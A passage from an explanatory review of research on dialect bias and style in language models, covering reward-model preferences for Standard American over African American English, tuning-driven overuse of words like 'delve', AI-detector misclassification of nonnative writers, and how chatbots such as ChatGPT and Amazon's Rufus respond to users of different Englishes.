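A preference for SAE in the reward model could push a chatbot towards SAE even if pretraining had taught it both varieties. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found such a preference in 17 reward models. Elle tested ten others in 2026 and found that the direction of the preference changed with the model and the task. The designs differ in ways that matter:

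| Test | What differed between varieties | Source of the AAE text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues | The answer to an AAE question | Conversion rules | All 17 models scored SAE higher |
| Mire and colleagues | A text with no question | People | 6 scored SAE higher, 9 AAE; 2 showed no clear difference |
| Elle | The question, with the same answer | People | 5 scored SAE higher, 3 AAE; 2 showed no clear difference |

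In the first test, Mire and colleagues used grammar and pronunciation rules to convert questions and answers from a standard reward-model benchmark into AAE. When the question was in AAE, every model still gave the SAE answer a higher score, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Accuracy at picking the better of two answers, the models' main task, fell by an average of 4 percentage points when the whole exchange was in AAE. One model correctly favoured a refusal for the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured the answer "1234" for "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

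The converted answers were often poor AAE. The rules produced "divusity" for "diversity" and "uploat" for "upload", which look more like typing errors than any variety of English. In an earlier evaluation, AAE-speaking linguistics students rated the naturalness of the pronunciation rules only 3.01 out of 5. A reward model that penalized misspellings would have scored these answers lower even if it did not penalize AAE grammar.

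The second test avoided this problem by using tweets and transcribed speech paired with human-written SAE equivalents, and the consistent preference for SAE disappeared. But the texts were not answers to anything, so the researchers had to leave the question blank, and it is unclear how a blank question affects reward models' scores.

Elle used questions from ReDial, where AAE speakers had written the AAE versions, and attached the same correct answer to the AAE and SAE versions of each question. Across the ten models, answers to programming problems scored higher when the question was in SAE, while answers to logic and planning problems scored slightly higher when it was in AAE. There was no clear difference for mathematics. These effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

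The difference between changing the question and changing the answer probably explains most of the disagreement. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues give the standard formula for how a reward changes a chatbot's probabilities:

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, r is the reward model's score and β sets how strongly the score counts. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities of all the answers to a question add up to 1. Suppose that before tuning, a chatbot answers in SAE 75% of the time and in AAE 25%, and that β times the score is 1 for the SAE answer and 0 for the AAE answer. After tuning, the SAE answer's share rises to 89%. If both scores were 5 higher, the share would still be 89%, because the increase cancels out.

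The difference that Elle's test measures may not affect a chatbot's choice between answers, because an AAE question could lower the score of every possible answer by the same amount. Developers usually train reward models to rank answers to the same question, so they have little reason to make scores comparable between questions. A reward model could therefore consistently prefer SAE answers, as Mire and colleagues found, and still show the unstable pattern that Elle found for questions.

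Differences between the underlying models may explain why the direction changed between reward models. Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian and colleagues found that it keeps some of that model's preferences. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Llama tended to favour words such as "freedom", and those built on Gemma words such as "love", even when developers had trained both on the same judgments. In Elle's test, a reward model built on a pretrained Llama scored SAE questions higher, while one from the same developer built on a post-trained Llama of the same size scored AAE questions higher.

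Elle also had reward models score single words and fragments as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in the AAE texts, such as "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate". But "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any variety of English, so this test is weak evidence of how the models treat AAE.

The evidence is fairly good that reward models prefer SAE to badly converted AAE, but weak that they prefer it to AAE as people write it. The evidence lacks an experiment that gives reward models a realistic question and two equally good answers, one of them written by an AAE speaker. Mire and colleagues recommend collecting such pairs. They also found very little AAE in the public preference data behind these models, so the models may have been trained on few examples of good AAE answers.

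Even a strong preference in a reward model may not carry over to the chatbot tuned with it. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reports that one reward model, Starling, ranked countries much as Americans do in opinion polls. But the chatbot tuned with Starling ranked them roughly as its pretrained model did, probably because such questions had rarely come up during tuning. The same could happen with AAE if a chatbot never produces an AAE answer during tuning, because the reward model would then have none to penalize.

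### Post-training and other Englishes

Ryan and colleagues also measured how post-training changed models' understanding of American, Indian and Nigerian English. They used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The model read each conversation up to the correct guess and had to supply the word.

Before post-training, the models correctly guessed only about 5–8% of the words, and the varieties differed by about 1 percentage point. Training on example answers then raised accuracy for all varieties, but unequally. In one version of Mistral, accuracy rose by 36.3 points for American conversations, 27.9 for Nigerian and 20.3 for Indian. The gap between varieties reached 17.1 points. Later training on preferences between answers had much less effect.

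Some of the gap may have existed before post-training. A model that fails on more than nine-tenths of the conversations has little room to do worse on some of them, so a difference in understanding may have shown up only once post-training taught the models to play the game. The conversations also differed by country, so some may have contained easier clues or references that an American-trained model knew better.

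Painter and colleagues ran the controlled training that Elle's study lacks, though their aim was to teach models other varieties of English. They trained three small models further on text from 18 varieties, then on ordinary example answers, and finally on preferences. After each stage, they tested the models on standard language tasks in SAE and on versions of the same tasks converted to AAE by rule.

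| Model | Score in SAE, before → after example answers | Score in AAE, before → after example answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 68.4 → 64.0 | 56.1 → 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 → 49.3 | 43.2 → 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 → 50.8 | 52.8 → 43.7 |

The gap between SAE and AAE scores narrowed in all three models, the opposite of what Ryan and colleagues found for Indian and Nigerian English. In Llama and Gemma, it narrowed mainly because the SAE score fell. Only Qwen became much better at AAE, and most of its improvement came from training on example answers, which contained no deliberate AAE. The final stage, training on preferences, changed the AAE scores by less than 2 points in every model.

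## Why chatbots overuse "delve" and what tuning adds to their style

Training on preferences barely changed those small models' scores in AAE, but post-training as a whole strongly affects how models write standard English. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its corpus, so a model that has only been pretrained should continue a news story with roughly a journalist's mix of words and constructions.

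### Human and model continuations of the same texts

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, tested this on 12,000 English texts, including academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, transcribed speech and film scripts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words each from every text. They gave six models the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second passage. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the pretrained and tuned versions of two sizes of Llama 3.

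A program then counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber used to distinguish registers. GPT-4o and the human authors used several of them at clearly different rates.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate (human authors = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | She left, slamming the door | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | That he lied is obvious | 2.6 |
| Noun made from a verb or adjective | the development of the town | 2.1 |
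| Paired words or phrases | clear and simple | 1.9 |
| Passive that names no agent | The window was broken | about 0.5 |

The tuned Llama models also overused the first four features, while the pretrained versions were much closer to the human rates. Larger models were generally no closer than smaller ones.

Every construction in the table is good SEAE, so tuning changed the register of the output but not the variety of English. The style also differs from academic prose, since scientific papers use many passives and GPT-4o used about half as many as the human writers did. GPT-4o wrote this way even when the passage it was given was dialogue or a blog post, which should have made a plainer style more probable.

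Vocabulary changed even more. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its continuations. The larger tuned Llama used "unease" 63 times as often as the human writers and "palpable" 47 times as often. The pretrained Llamas' most overused words look like accidents. For example, "Deborah" tops the smaller model's list largely because one continuation repeated the name 308 times.

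The comparison is a little unfair to the tuned models. Pretraining teaches models to continue a text, but a tuned model may treat the request as a writing assignment and produce showier prose. Users often give chatbots writing assignments, though, so they will still see this style. The contrast between pretrained and tuned versions also comes only from Llama, because OpenAI has not released a pretrained GPT-4o.

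Later work suggests that the pattern has lasted. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compares model-written news with New York Times articles and finds that newer tuned models vary their grammar, and especially their vocabulary, less than older untuned ones. The models differ in age as well as tuning, so this is weaker evidence about the cause. In a user study for *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays people wrote with a language model had half as many pronouns as essays written without one, and 14% more nouns.

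Chatbots also differ from one another. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that researchers used characteristic words to identify, with 97% accuracy, which model had written a text. If chatbots had simply absorbed the register of the web, they should be harder to tell apart, although their developers also train them on different text.

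### Looking for "delve" in the training data

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They discarded words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron". They also had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the remaining words, 21 were more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. Among them was "delves", which had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in PubMed. Almost all of the 21 were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared, and such words may since have spread into speech.

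If ChatGPT were reproducing its training data, these words should be about as common in that data as in its output. OpenAI has not published the data, so Juzek and Ward used four other collections of text as substitutes. The table gives uses per million words for five of the 21 words.

| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | PubMed | Preprint abstracts | Mostly news | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
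| delves | 183.2 | 23.0 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| intricate | 163.0 | 316.1 | 6.2 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| underscores | 60.4 | 1,048.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| realm | 10.7 | 54.5 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 1.5 |

ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" 57 times as often as the preprints, the collection where it was most common, so no plausible mixture of these sources would produce that rate. Juzek and Ward say that the same holds for the 21 words in general, but their figures include four exceptions. "Boasts" is more common in the news collection than in ChatGPT's abstracts, and "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing" are more common in the preprints. For those words, ChatGPT may just have used the vocabulary of one genre when writing in another.

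The overused words also changed quickly. From ChatGPT-3.5 to GPT-4o mini, "delves" fell by 87% while "underscores" became 17 times as common. The method may explain some of the change, because GPT-4o mini wrote its abstracts from ChatGPT-3.5's summaries. OpenAI may also have acted on complaints about "delve", or its annotators may have begun to avoid the word.

### Pretrained and tuned models

Juzek and Ward tested whether the architecture was responsible by comparing the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2, which share an architecture. They measured each version's average uncertainty per word on the human abstracts and on ChatGPT's. The pretrained version scored almost the same on both (1.616 and 1.633). The chat version scored 1.051 on the human abstracts and 0.886 on ChatGPT's, so tuning had reduced the model's uncertainty more on chatbot prose.

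That suggests the architecture is not the cause, but the result is weak evidence about particular words, because ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in many other ways. The measure is also a poor guide to how hard text is to predict. The published formula multiplies each log probability by the probability, so a very improbable word adds almost nothing to the total.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the pretrained and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts, then counted words in the results. The tuned model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the pretrained model. The exact ratio is unreliable because the pretrained model used the word only once or twice in the whole sample, but the tuned model used it around a hundred times. Of 32 words that earlier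 researchers had identified as typical of chatbots, 28 were more common after tuning.

These results agree with those of Reinhart and colleagues and make post-training the most likely source of the overuse. It is less clear which part of post-training is responsible. Juzek and Ward suspect that the overuse comes from people's judgments of which answer is better, and say that training on example answers is not known to cause it. But developers often take example answers from other chatbots, and a model trained on answers full of "delve" would pick up the word even if no judge had preferred it.

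### Do people prefer these words?

Juzek and Ward ran two experiments to see whether judges reward such words. In the 2024 experiment, 201 people in India chose between ChatGPT-written abstracts with and without words from the list. They showed no significant preference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the version without it by about 58% to 42%. Forcing ChatGPT to use certain words had probably made some abstracts worse, since a word like "surpasses" reads badly in an abstract that doesn't describe one thing exceeding another.

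For the 2025 experiment, the researchers generated hundreds of versions of each abstract and chose pairs of similar length, one with many of the words that tuning had promoted and one with few. They recruited 400 people from countries where AI companies often hire annotators, 90% of them in Africa, and excluded nearly half for inattention or haste. The rest chose the version with more of those words 52.4% of the time.

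Juzek and Ward call the 52.4% preference highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. They also ran an analysis that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts. It gives the same 52.4%, but they tested whether that figure differs from zero, not from 50%, which is the relevant comparison. The published numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split and could plausibly be due to chance.

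If the preference is real, tuning could still turn it into a large effect. Developers commonly train a reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one to the other. Here that difference would be

ln(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096.

If β, the weight that tuning gives to the scores, is 10, a difference of 0.096 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^0.96, or about 2.6. If a chatbot chose between two answers and initially gave the favoured one 10% of the time, tuning would raise that share to about 23%. With β at 40, the share would rise to 84%. Both values of β are invented, but judges could create a conspicuous habit in this way without noticing their own preference.

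The 2025 experiment did not test "delve" itself. Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing one of the original 21 words, because they expected people to recognize those words as signs of AI.

### Nigerian and Kenyan annotators

The popular explanation is that "delve" comes from African English. In 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that he had noticed the word in a business pitch he received. According to a magazine article quoted on the blog page *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025), many who objected to the post were Nigerians, for whom such words are ordinary. Some concluded that chatbots had learned the word from Nigerian web pages, while others thought that annotators in Nigeria or Kenya had rewarded it during post-training.

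Some evidence supports the annotator explanation. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, lists Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines among the countries with known annotator communities. Chooi also found forms of "delve" about four times as often in a corpus of written Nigerian English as in an American one. However, the Nigerian count was five word pairs, which is probably only two or three uses, since each use normally appears in one pair with the word before it and another with the word after.

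Even at face value, a fourfold difference is far too small to explain how often the chatbot uses "delve". The Nigerian corpus has roughly 6 uses per million words, while ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts had about 209 uses of the same forms. If Nigerian annotators were responsible, tuning must have amplified a preference for the word far beyond how often they write it.

Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which samples many national varieties, and found that they weren't especially common in any of them. This is weak evidence against the idea, because most of the national samples have about a million words, and a word that speakers use a few times per million may appear only a few times in each.

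Chooi tested more directly whether Nigerian annotators influence a model's English. In March 2024, Scale AI, which supplies annotation to AI developers, closed its Remotasks platform to workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. Meta released Llama 2 before the closure and Llama 3.1 four months after it. If Nigerian annotators have an influence, tuning should have moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English, but not Llama 3.1. Chooi compared how often pairs of neighbouring words occurred in each model's answers and in the two human corpora, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

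| Model | Distance from Nigerian corpus | Distance from US corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, pretrained | 0.6913 | 0.7062 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 |
| Llama 3.1, pretrained | 0.6915 | 0.7064 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 |

Tuning moved both models away from both corpora. Llama 2 came closer to Nigerian English only in relative terms, because it moved 0.0033 farther from American English. All four models, including the two that no annotator had influenced, were nearer to the Nigerian corpus than to the American one, probably because the corpora contain different kinds of writing, a problem Chooi acknowledges.

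The clearest difference was in contractions. After tuning, Llama 2 preferred "it is" and "is not", while Llama 3.1 moved towards "it's". Chooi connects the uncontracted forms with the formal English that Nigerian schools teach. But Meta could have changed its example answers between the two releases, and Chooi only infers that Meta used Scale AI's annotators. "Delve" became more common in both models after tuning, and the final rate was higher in Llama 3.1, the model tuned after the closure. Chooi rightly considers the counts too small to be conclusive.

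A preference among African annotators need not come from their variety of English. Juzek and Ward suggest that annotators tend to be young, and that hurried people may take impressive words as a sign of quality. Neither explanation is specific to Africa. The two experiments also included no American or British participants for comparison. Showing the same pairs of abstracts to people in Lagos, Nairobi and Chicago would be a simple test of whether the preference is regional.

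### Writers mistaken for machines

Whatever its origin, the resemblance exposes people who write formally to suspicion of using a chatbot. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the Kenyan writer marcusolang admits to sharing some habits with chatbots, such as balanced sentences, transitional phrases and the occasional dash, but says it is ChatGPT that writes like the millions of people who had the same kind of schooling. This is consistent with the annotator hypothesis, but equally consistent with a model having learned formal English from books, so the essay is better evidence of how the suspicion affects a writer than of where the style came from.

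Software has made similar mistakes for a different reason. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reprints a 2023 test of seven AI-text detectors. The detectors classified more than half of a set of TOEFL essays by nonnative speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven misclassified had especially low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their words.

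The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more native. The detectors flagged far fewer of these essays, even though a chatbot had now helped to write them. When the eighth-graders' word choices were simplified, the detectors flagged more of their essays. Someone who learned English at school could therefore be suspected of using a chatbot for writing too plainly, by detectors like these, or for using elaborate words, by a reader who is suspicious of "delve".

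Results from 2023 do not describe current detectors. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts a reply from Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities. Turnitin reported that its error rates differed significantly between native and nonnative writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. This is the company's own finding about one product. The paper also notes anecdotal evidence that detectors and human readers also mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

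The broadest recent evidence comes from *Style as a Confound* (2026), which tested 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents before and after professional English editing. The author and content of each document stayed the same, so a detector that ignored style should have given both versions similar scores. Some detectors rated the edited versions less likely to be AI-generated and others more likely, but the change was large enough to matter in only 7 of the 13. Editing a nonnative writer's paper into SEAE may therefore make some detectors less likely to flag it and others more likely. The study measured changes in scores, so it does not show how many honest writers each detector would wrongly flag after editing.

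### Optional "that" and condemned grammar

Grammar books accept both "I think that he left" and "I think he left", but they condemn "I seen him", although many English speakers say it. Duncan (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have sociolinguistic competence?*, used this contrast to find out which kinds of variation a chatbot retains. He had ChatGPT generate interviews like those linguists use to record everyday speech, then counted seven grammatical features that vary between speakers.

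ChatGPT left out "that" about as often as people do, and, as with people, whether it did so depended on the surrounding grammar. But its omissions did not vary with social factors the way people's do. For features where one form is considered incorrect, it produced almost no variation, even though it was imitating speech.

Pretraining can explain how models use the optional "that". Edited text often includes it and often omits it, a model learns the contexts that favour each choice, and judges have little reason to reward one over the other. Pretraining can also explain why SEAE is available as a default, and probably most of the preference for American spelling. It cannot easily explain GPT-4o's heavy use of participial clauses and "tapestry", because similar habits appeared in the Llama models only after tuning. Tuned models also used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as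 human authors, which suggests that post-training can suppress words as well as promote them.

Either pretraining or post-training could explain why the condemned forms are missing. Copy editors and filters remove most of them from the training text, and people who judge answers may rate an answer lower for using them. Duncan attributes the absence to both stages, but he tested only ChatGPT, whose pretrained version is not public. Generating the same interviews with a pretrained Llama and its tuned counterpart would separate the two explanations. If the pretrained model's speakers sometimes said "I seen him" and the tuned model's never did, post-training would have removed a form the model had already learned.

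## How ChatGPT answers users of ten varieties of English

A chatbot that writes standard English by default could still adjust its English to suit each user, as Foxy Boston adjusted hers to her two interviewers. To test whether ChatGPT does this, Fleisig and colleagues sent it messages in ten varieties of English, then asked speakers of each variety to rate the replies.

### What survived in the replies

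The ten varieties were SAE, Standard British English and eight that the researchers call "minoritized": African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. For each variety, they took about 50 informal messages about everyday subjects, such as family news and travel tips, from existing collections. They presented each message to GPT-3.5 Turbo as one it had received and told it to write back.

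They also chose ten features of each variety that linguists consider distinctive, such as the missing "is" in AAE. Two team members independently checked every message and reply for each feature and agreed almost perfectly. The counts below are averages of their two counts, so some include halves.

| Variety | Source of messages | Features in messages | Features in replies | Replies as share of messages |
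|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | Reddit | 295 | 230 | 78% |
| Standard British | Reddit | 291 | 210 | 72% |
| Indian | Letters | 73 | 12 | 16% |
| Nigerian | Letters | 44 | 5.5 | 13% |
| Kenyan | Letters | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Irish | Letters | 26 | 1 | 4% |
| African American | Tweets | 63 | 2 | 3% |
| Scottish | Letters | 37 | 1 | 3% |
| Singaporean | Text messages | 40 | 1 | 3% |
| Jamaican | Letters | 51 | 1 | 2% |

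The gap between 78% and 2% does not mean that ChatGPT adapted much more to Americans than to Jamaicans. A chatbot that always wrote SAE, whatever English its users wrote, would score highly in the first row, because many of the SAE features, such as the -s in "he swims", occur in almost any paragraph of standard English. It would also do well in the second row, because nearly all the British features that survived are equally normal in American English.

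Vocabulary allows a fairer comparison, since a reply in plain SAE would not normally contain these words.

| Words particular to the variety | Messages with such words | Replies with such words | Replies as share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ("flat") | 32.5 | 16.5 | 51% |
| Borrowed words in Indian English ("chappattis") | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| Borrowed words in Nigerian English ("oyibo") | 6 | 2 | 33% |
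| Borrowed words in Kenyan English ("shamba") | 19.5 | 5 | 26% |
| African American ("put on blast") | 16 | 2 | 13% |
| Borrowed words in Scottish English ("Hogmanay") | 21.5 | 1 | 5% |

British English still comes first, but Indian English is now much closer to it. Many of the remaining words only repeat the user's own. For example, one Kenyan letter mentioned beer, music and "nyawa-choma" (grilled meat), and ChatGPT's reply listed all three, changing the spelling to "nyama choma".

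ChatGPT picked up some of its users' words but almost none of their grammar. About 15 of the AAE messages left out "is" or "are", but none of the replies did. About 20 of the Indian English messages left out an article, as in "I was research fellow", while annotators counted an average of 0.5 replies that did so.

### Retention and the number of speakers

Fleisig and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT keeps more features of a variety if its training data included more text in that variety. They could not count the training text, so they compared retention with population instead, using each country's population as an upper limit on the number of speakers, and the Black population of the United States for AAE. Among the eight minoritized varieties, larger populations were associated with higher retention. India, Nigeria and Kenya rank first, second and third in both population and retention.

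The correlation depends almost entirely on those three countries. Replies to the other five varieties contained only one or two features each, so their order means very little. One more Jamaican feature would have moved Jamaican English from last place to first among the five.

Borrowed words made up about half of the features that ChatGPT kept in its replies to Indian, Nigerian and Kenyan English. Retention may therefore depend on how often the writers happened to mention local food or customs that a reply would naturally mention again.

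Population is a poor proxy for the amount of training text. Most people in India do not write English online, while a much larger share of African Americans do. The correlation also leaves out SAE and British English. Britain has less than a third of Nigeria's population but far more published English, so including it would probably have weakened the link with population even if training text is the cause. The training-text explanation is plausible, especially given how little AAE the open corpora contain, but this correlation barely supports it.

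### How native speakers rated the replies

For the second study, the researchers recruited at least 11 speakers of each variety through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read 12 messages with replies and rated the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as comprehension and condescension. Half were ordinary replies from GPT-3.5. For the other half, the researchers had told GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to imitate the sender.

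One Jamaican letter gave news of a new home and school and asked after the family. ChatGPT replied as a relative, in relaxed but standard English. It said it was great to hear school was going well, that friends would come in time, and that Mama and a long list of others were fine. One Jamaican participant, commenting on the survey as a whole, was rather impressed by how much patois ChatGPT had understood.

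Other participants were less pleased. A Nigerian felt slightly stereotyped, and a Singaporean found some replies too formal and a little robotic. An African American participant said the replies seemed slightly off because a chatbot can't switch between ways of speaking as AAE speakers are used to doing.

The table compares GPT-3.5's ordinary replies to the eight minoritized varieties with its replies to SAE and British English. The figures come from the conference paper by Fleisig and colleagues. An earlier preprint gave slightly different figures because it included 14 participants who were not familiar enough with the variety they rated.

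| Quality | Average rating for minoritized varieties |
|---|---|
| Demeaning content | 25% higher |
| Stereotyping | 19% higher |
| Condescension | 15% higher |
| Respect | 10% higher |
| Naturalness | 8% lower |
| Comprehension of the message | 9% lower |

These percentages are relative differences between average ratings, so a 25% increase does not mean that a quarter of the replies were demeaning. It could mean, for example, that the average rose from 1.6 to 2.0 on the five-point scale. The higher rating for respect is surprising given the other ratings. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that participants may have found standard English itself more respectful, which would be an effect of standard language ideology.

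The averages also hide differences between varieties. Participants found the replies to Jamaican and Indian English the most demeaning, and those to Jamaican and Singaporean English particularly condescending. Replies to every minoritized variety except AAE seemed more stereotyping than replies to the standard varieties. The researchers did not expect this exception and do not know whether OpenAI had worked on AAE specifically.

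Part of the gap may come from the design of the survey. Participants rated replies only to their own variety, so a difference between Jamaicans and Americans could reflect how each group uses a five-point scale, or what the original messages were about. The questions on stereotyping and demeaning content also asked about attitudes to "the particular type of English used in the input". An American who had read an ordinary Reddit post might not know of any stereotype about that kind of English and so would choose the lowest rating. The questions about comprehension and condescension did not mention the type of English, so their smaller gaps of 9% and 15% are probably better evidence.

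### Replies that imitate the user

For the imitation test, the researchers told the models to match the sender's dialect, formality and tone. The first column of results below compares GPT-3.5 with and without this instruction. The second compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 when both received it.

| Average rating, all ten varieties | Effect of telling GPT-3.5 to imitate | GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5, both imitating |
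|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | +9% | +18% |
| Comprehension | −6% | +10% |
| Formality | −14% | −20% |
| Warmth | no clear change | +6% |

GPT-4 seemed to understand people better and sounded warmer, but its imitations were more stereotyped. One Singaporean called the exaggerated Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) in a reply "slightly cringeworthy". An AAE speaker was disturbed by the very idea of chatbots reproducing AAE, so making the imitations more accurate would not settle whether chatbots should imitate their users.

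Stereotyping increased most in GPT-4's imitations of Americans and Britons, by 39%, compared with 14% for the other varieties. The gap between the two groups narrowed because replies to standard English became worse. The word "dialect" in the instruction may have encouraged GPT-4 to caricature even people who had written fairly neutral English. The researchers ran GPT-4 only with this instruction, so the study does not show how it ordinarily replies.

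### Newer chatbots

Developers have since replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several times. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five deployed chatbots and many open models on 287 requests for help with everyday tasks. Each request appeared in SAE and in other varieties, including AAE, British English and Nigerian Pidgin, with the same content. The researchers ignored any phrase a model copied from the request, so repeating "nyama choma" would not have counted.

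Their measure of how far a model matches its users is

convergence = (difference between the replies) / (difference between the requests).

Suppose AAE forms appear in 40% of the places where they could occur in AAE requests, and never in SAE requests. If they appear in 2% of the possible places in replies to AAE requests, and never in replies to SAE requests, convergence is 0.02 / 0.40, or 0.05. A model that fully matched its users would score 1.

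| What the user wrote in | Convergence across five deployed chatbots |
|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.116 to 0.502 |
| British spelling | 0.089 to 0.207 |
| Informal standard English | at most 0.053 |
| African American English | at most 0.009 |

The chatbots of 2026 thus match AAE no more than GPT-3.5 did. Nigerian Pidgin is the exception. Linguists often treat it as a language separate from English, and a chatbot may reply in it for the same reason that users expect replies in French or Hindi when they write in those languages. If so, speakers of a variety further from SAE may be more likely to get a reply in it. However, the rows are only loosely comparable, because the researchers counted Pidgin features and British spellings per 100 words instead of per place where they could occur.

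Kou and colleagues also followed ten families of open models through every stage of training, which helps separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Post-training made OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, less responsive to British users. Its convergence with British spelling was 0.171 after pretraining, 0.120 after training on example answers, and 0.058 after training on preferences.

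Convergence with AAE, by contrast, was only 0.022 even before post-training, and training on example answers reduced it to almost zero.

The model had learned some AAE, however. When the researchers asked the tuned version to reply in AAE, it used AAE features at 57% of the rate found in authentic text, compared with about 1% in its ordinary replies. It may not have done so unprompted because the answer to a question on a web page usually comes from a different person, who may well write a different variety, so an AAE question is weak evidence that an AAE answer will follow. Another possible reason is that the researchers produced the dialect versions of the requests by rule, and a pretrained model might respond more strongly to AAE that people had written themselves.

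The same study found a subtler difference in how preference training treats varieties. For each request, the researchers compared how training changed the probability of a reply that matched the user's variety with how it changed the probability of the same reply in SAE. After adjusting for how probable each reply was before training, they found that the change favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish in all ten families. The average difference was 0.020 nats per token, or about 2% in the probability of each token.

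This is weak evidence that training favours prestigious varieties as such. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison sets spelling against grammar and slang, which a model might treat differently whoever uses them. They also added the adjusted test after registering their plans. The originally planned test gave a result in the same direction in nine families, but a clear one in only two.

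Research on general style seems at first to contradict these results. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) analysed real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that the chatbot adapted to its users' style much more than people adapt to each other's. Users adjusted to ChatGPT about as much as they would to another person. An earlier experiment, *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), also found strong adaptation, though the amount varied by feature.

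The studies measure different things. Blevins counted features such as function words ("the", "of", "I"), whose frequencies can vary widely within standard English, so a chatbot can use more pronouns with a user who uses many and still never leave out "is". Blevins also studied conversations with several turns, which give a model more of the user's writing to follow than a single request does.

### Amazon's shopping assistant

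A reply in standard English may still be useful if the chatbot has understood the question. Harvey and colleagues tested this on Rufus, which Amazon built on its own language model and released to all its US customers in 2024. They took example questions that Amazon had published, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean, and used a rule-based program to convert them into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English.

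The researchers then altered each version in stages, first removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typos. They typed all 720 resulting prompts, including the SAE ones, into Amazon's mobile app. They marked whether Rufus gave a wrong answer and whether it seemed unsure, for example by asking for more details.

Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in SAE. It was also unsure significantly more often when the question was in Indian or Singaporean English. Typos made these problems worse, and Rufus was less able to work out the meaning of a misspelled question if it was also in one of these varieties.

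Much of the problem came from leaving out "is", as in the question about a washable jacket that Rufus answered with links to other jackets. Rufus failed on 25 of 36 questions (69%) about a specific product when they left out the word, as AAE and Singaporean English allow, compared with 6 of 108 (6%) when they included it. In all 25 cases, Rufus started a product search.

Rufus may have learned to treat phrases without a verb as searches, since "this jacket machine washable" looks like something a shopper would type into a search box. If so, the failure comes from the design of a shopping tool and might not occur in a general chatbot. Amazon could probably fix it by training Rufus on questions of this kind.

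The program that wrote the dialect versions changes grammar and some pronunciation spellings but not vocabulary, and it changes some varieties more than others. Many of the Chicano English questions were identical to the SAE ones, while some Appalachian versions had so many changes that the researchers replaced them. The lack of a clear difference for Chicano English may therefore only reflect how little the program changed the questions. The result for the missing "is" is more reliable because it comes from comparing questions that were otherwise the same.

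### Less fluent English

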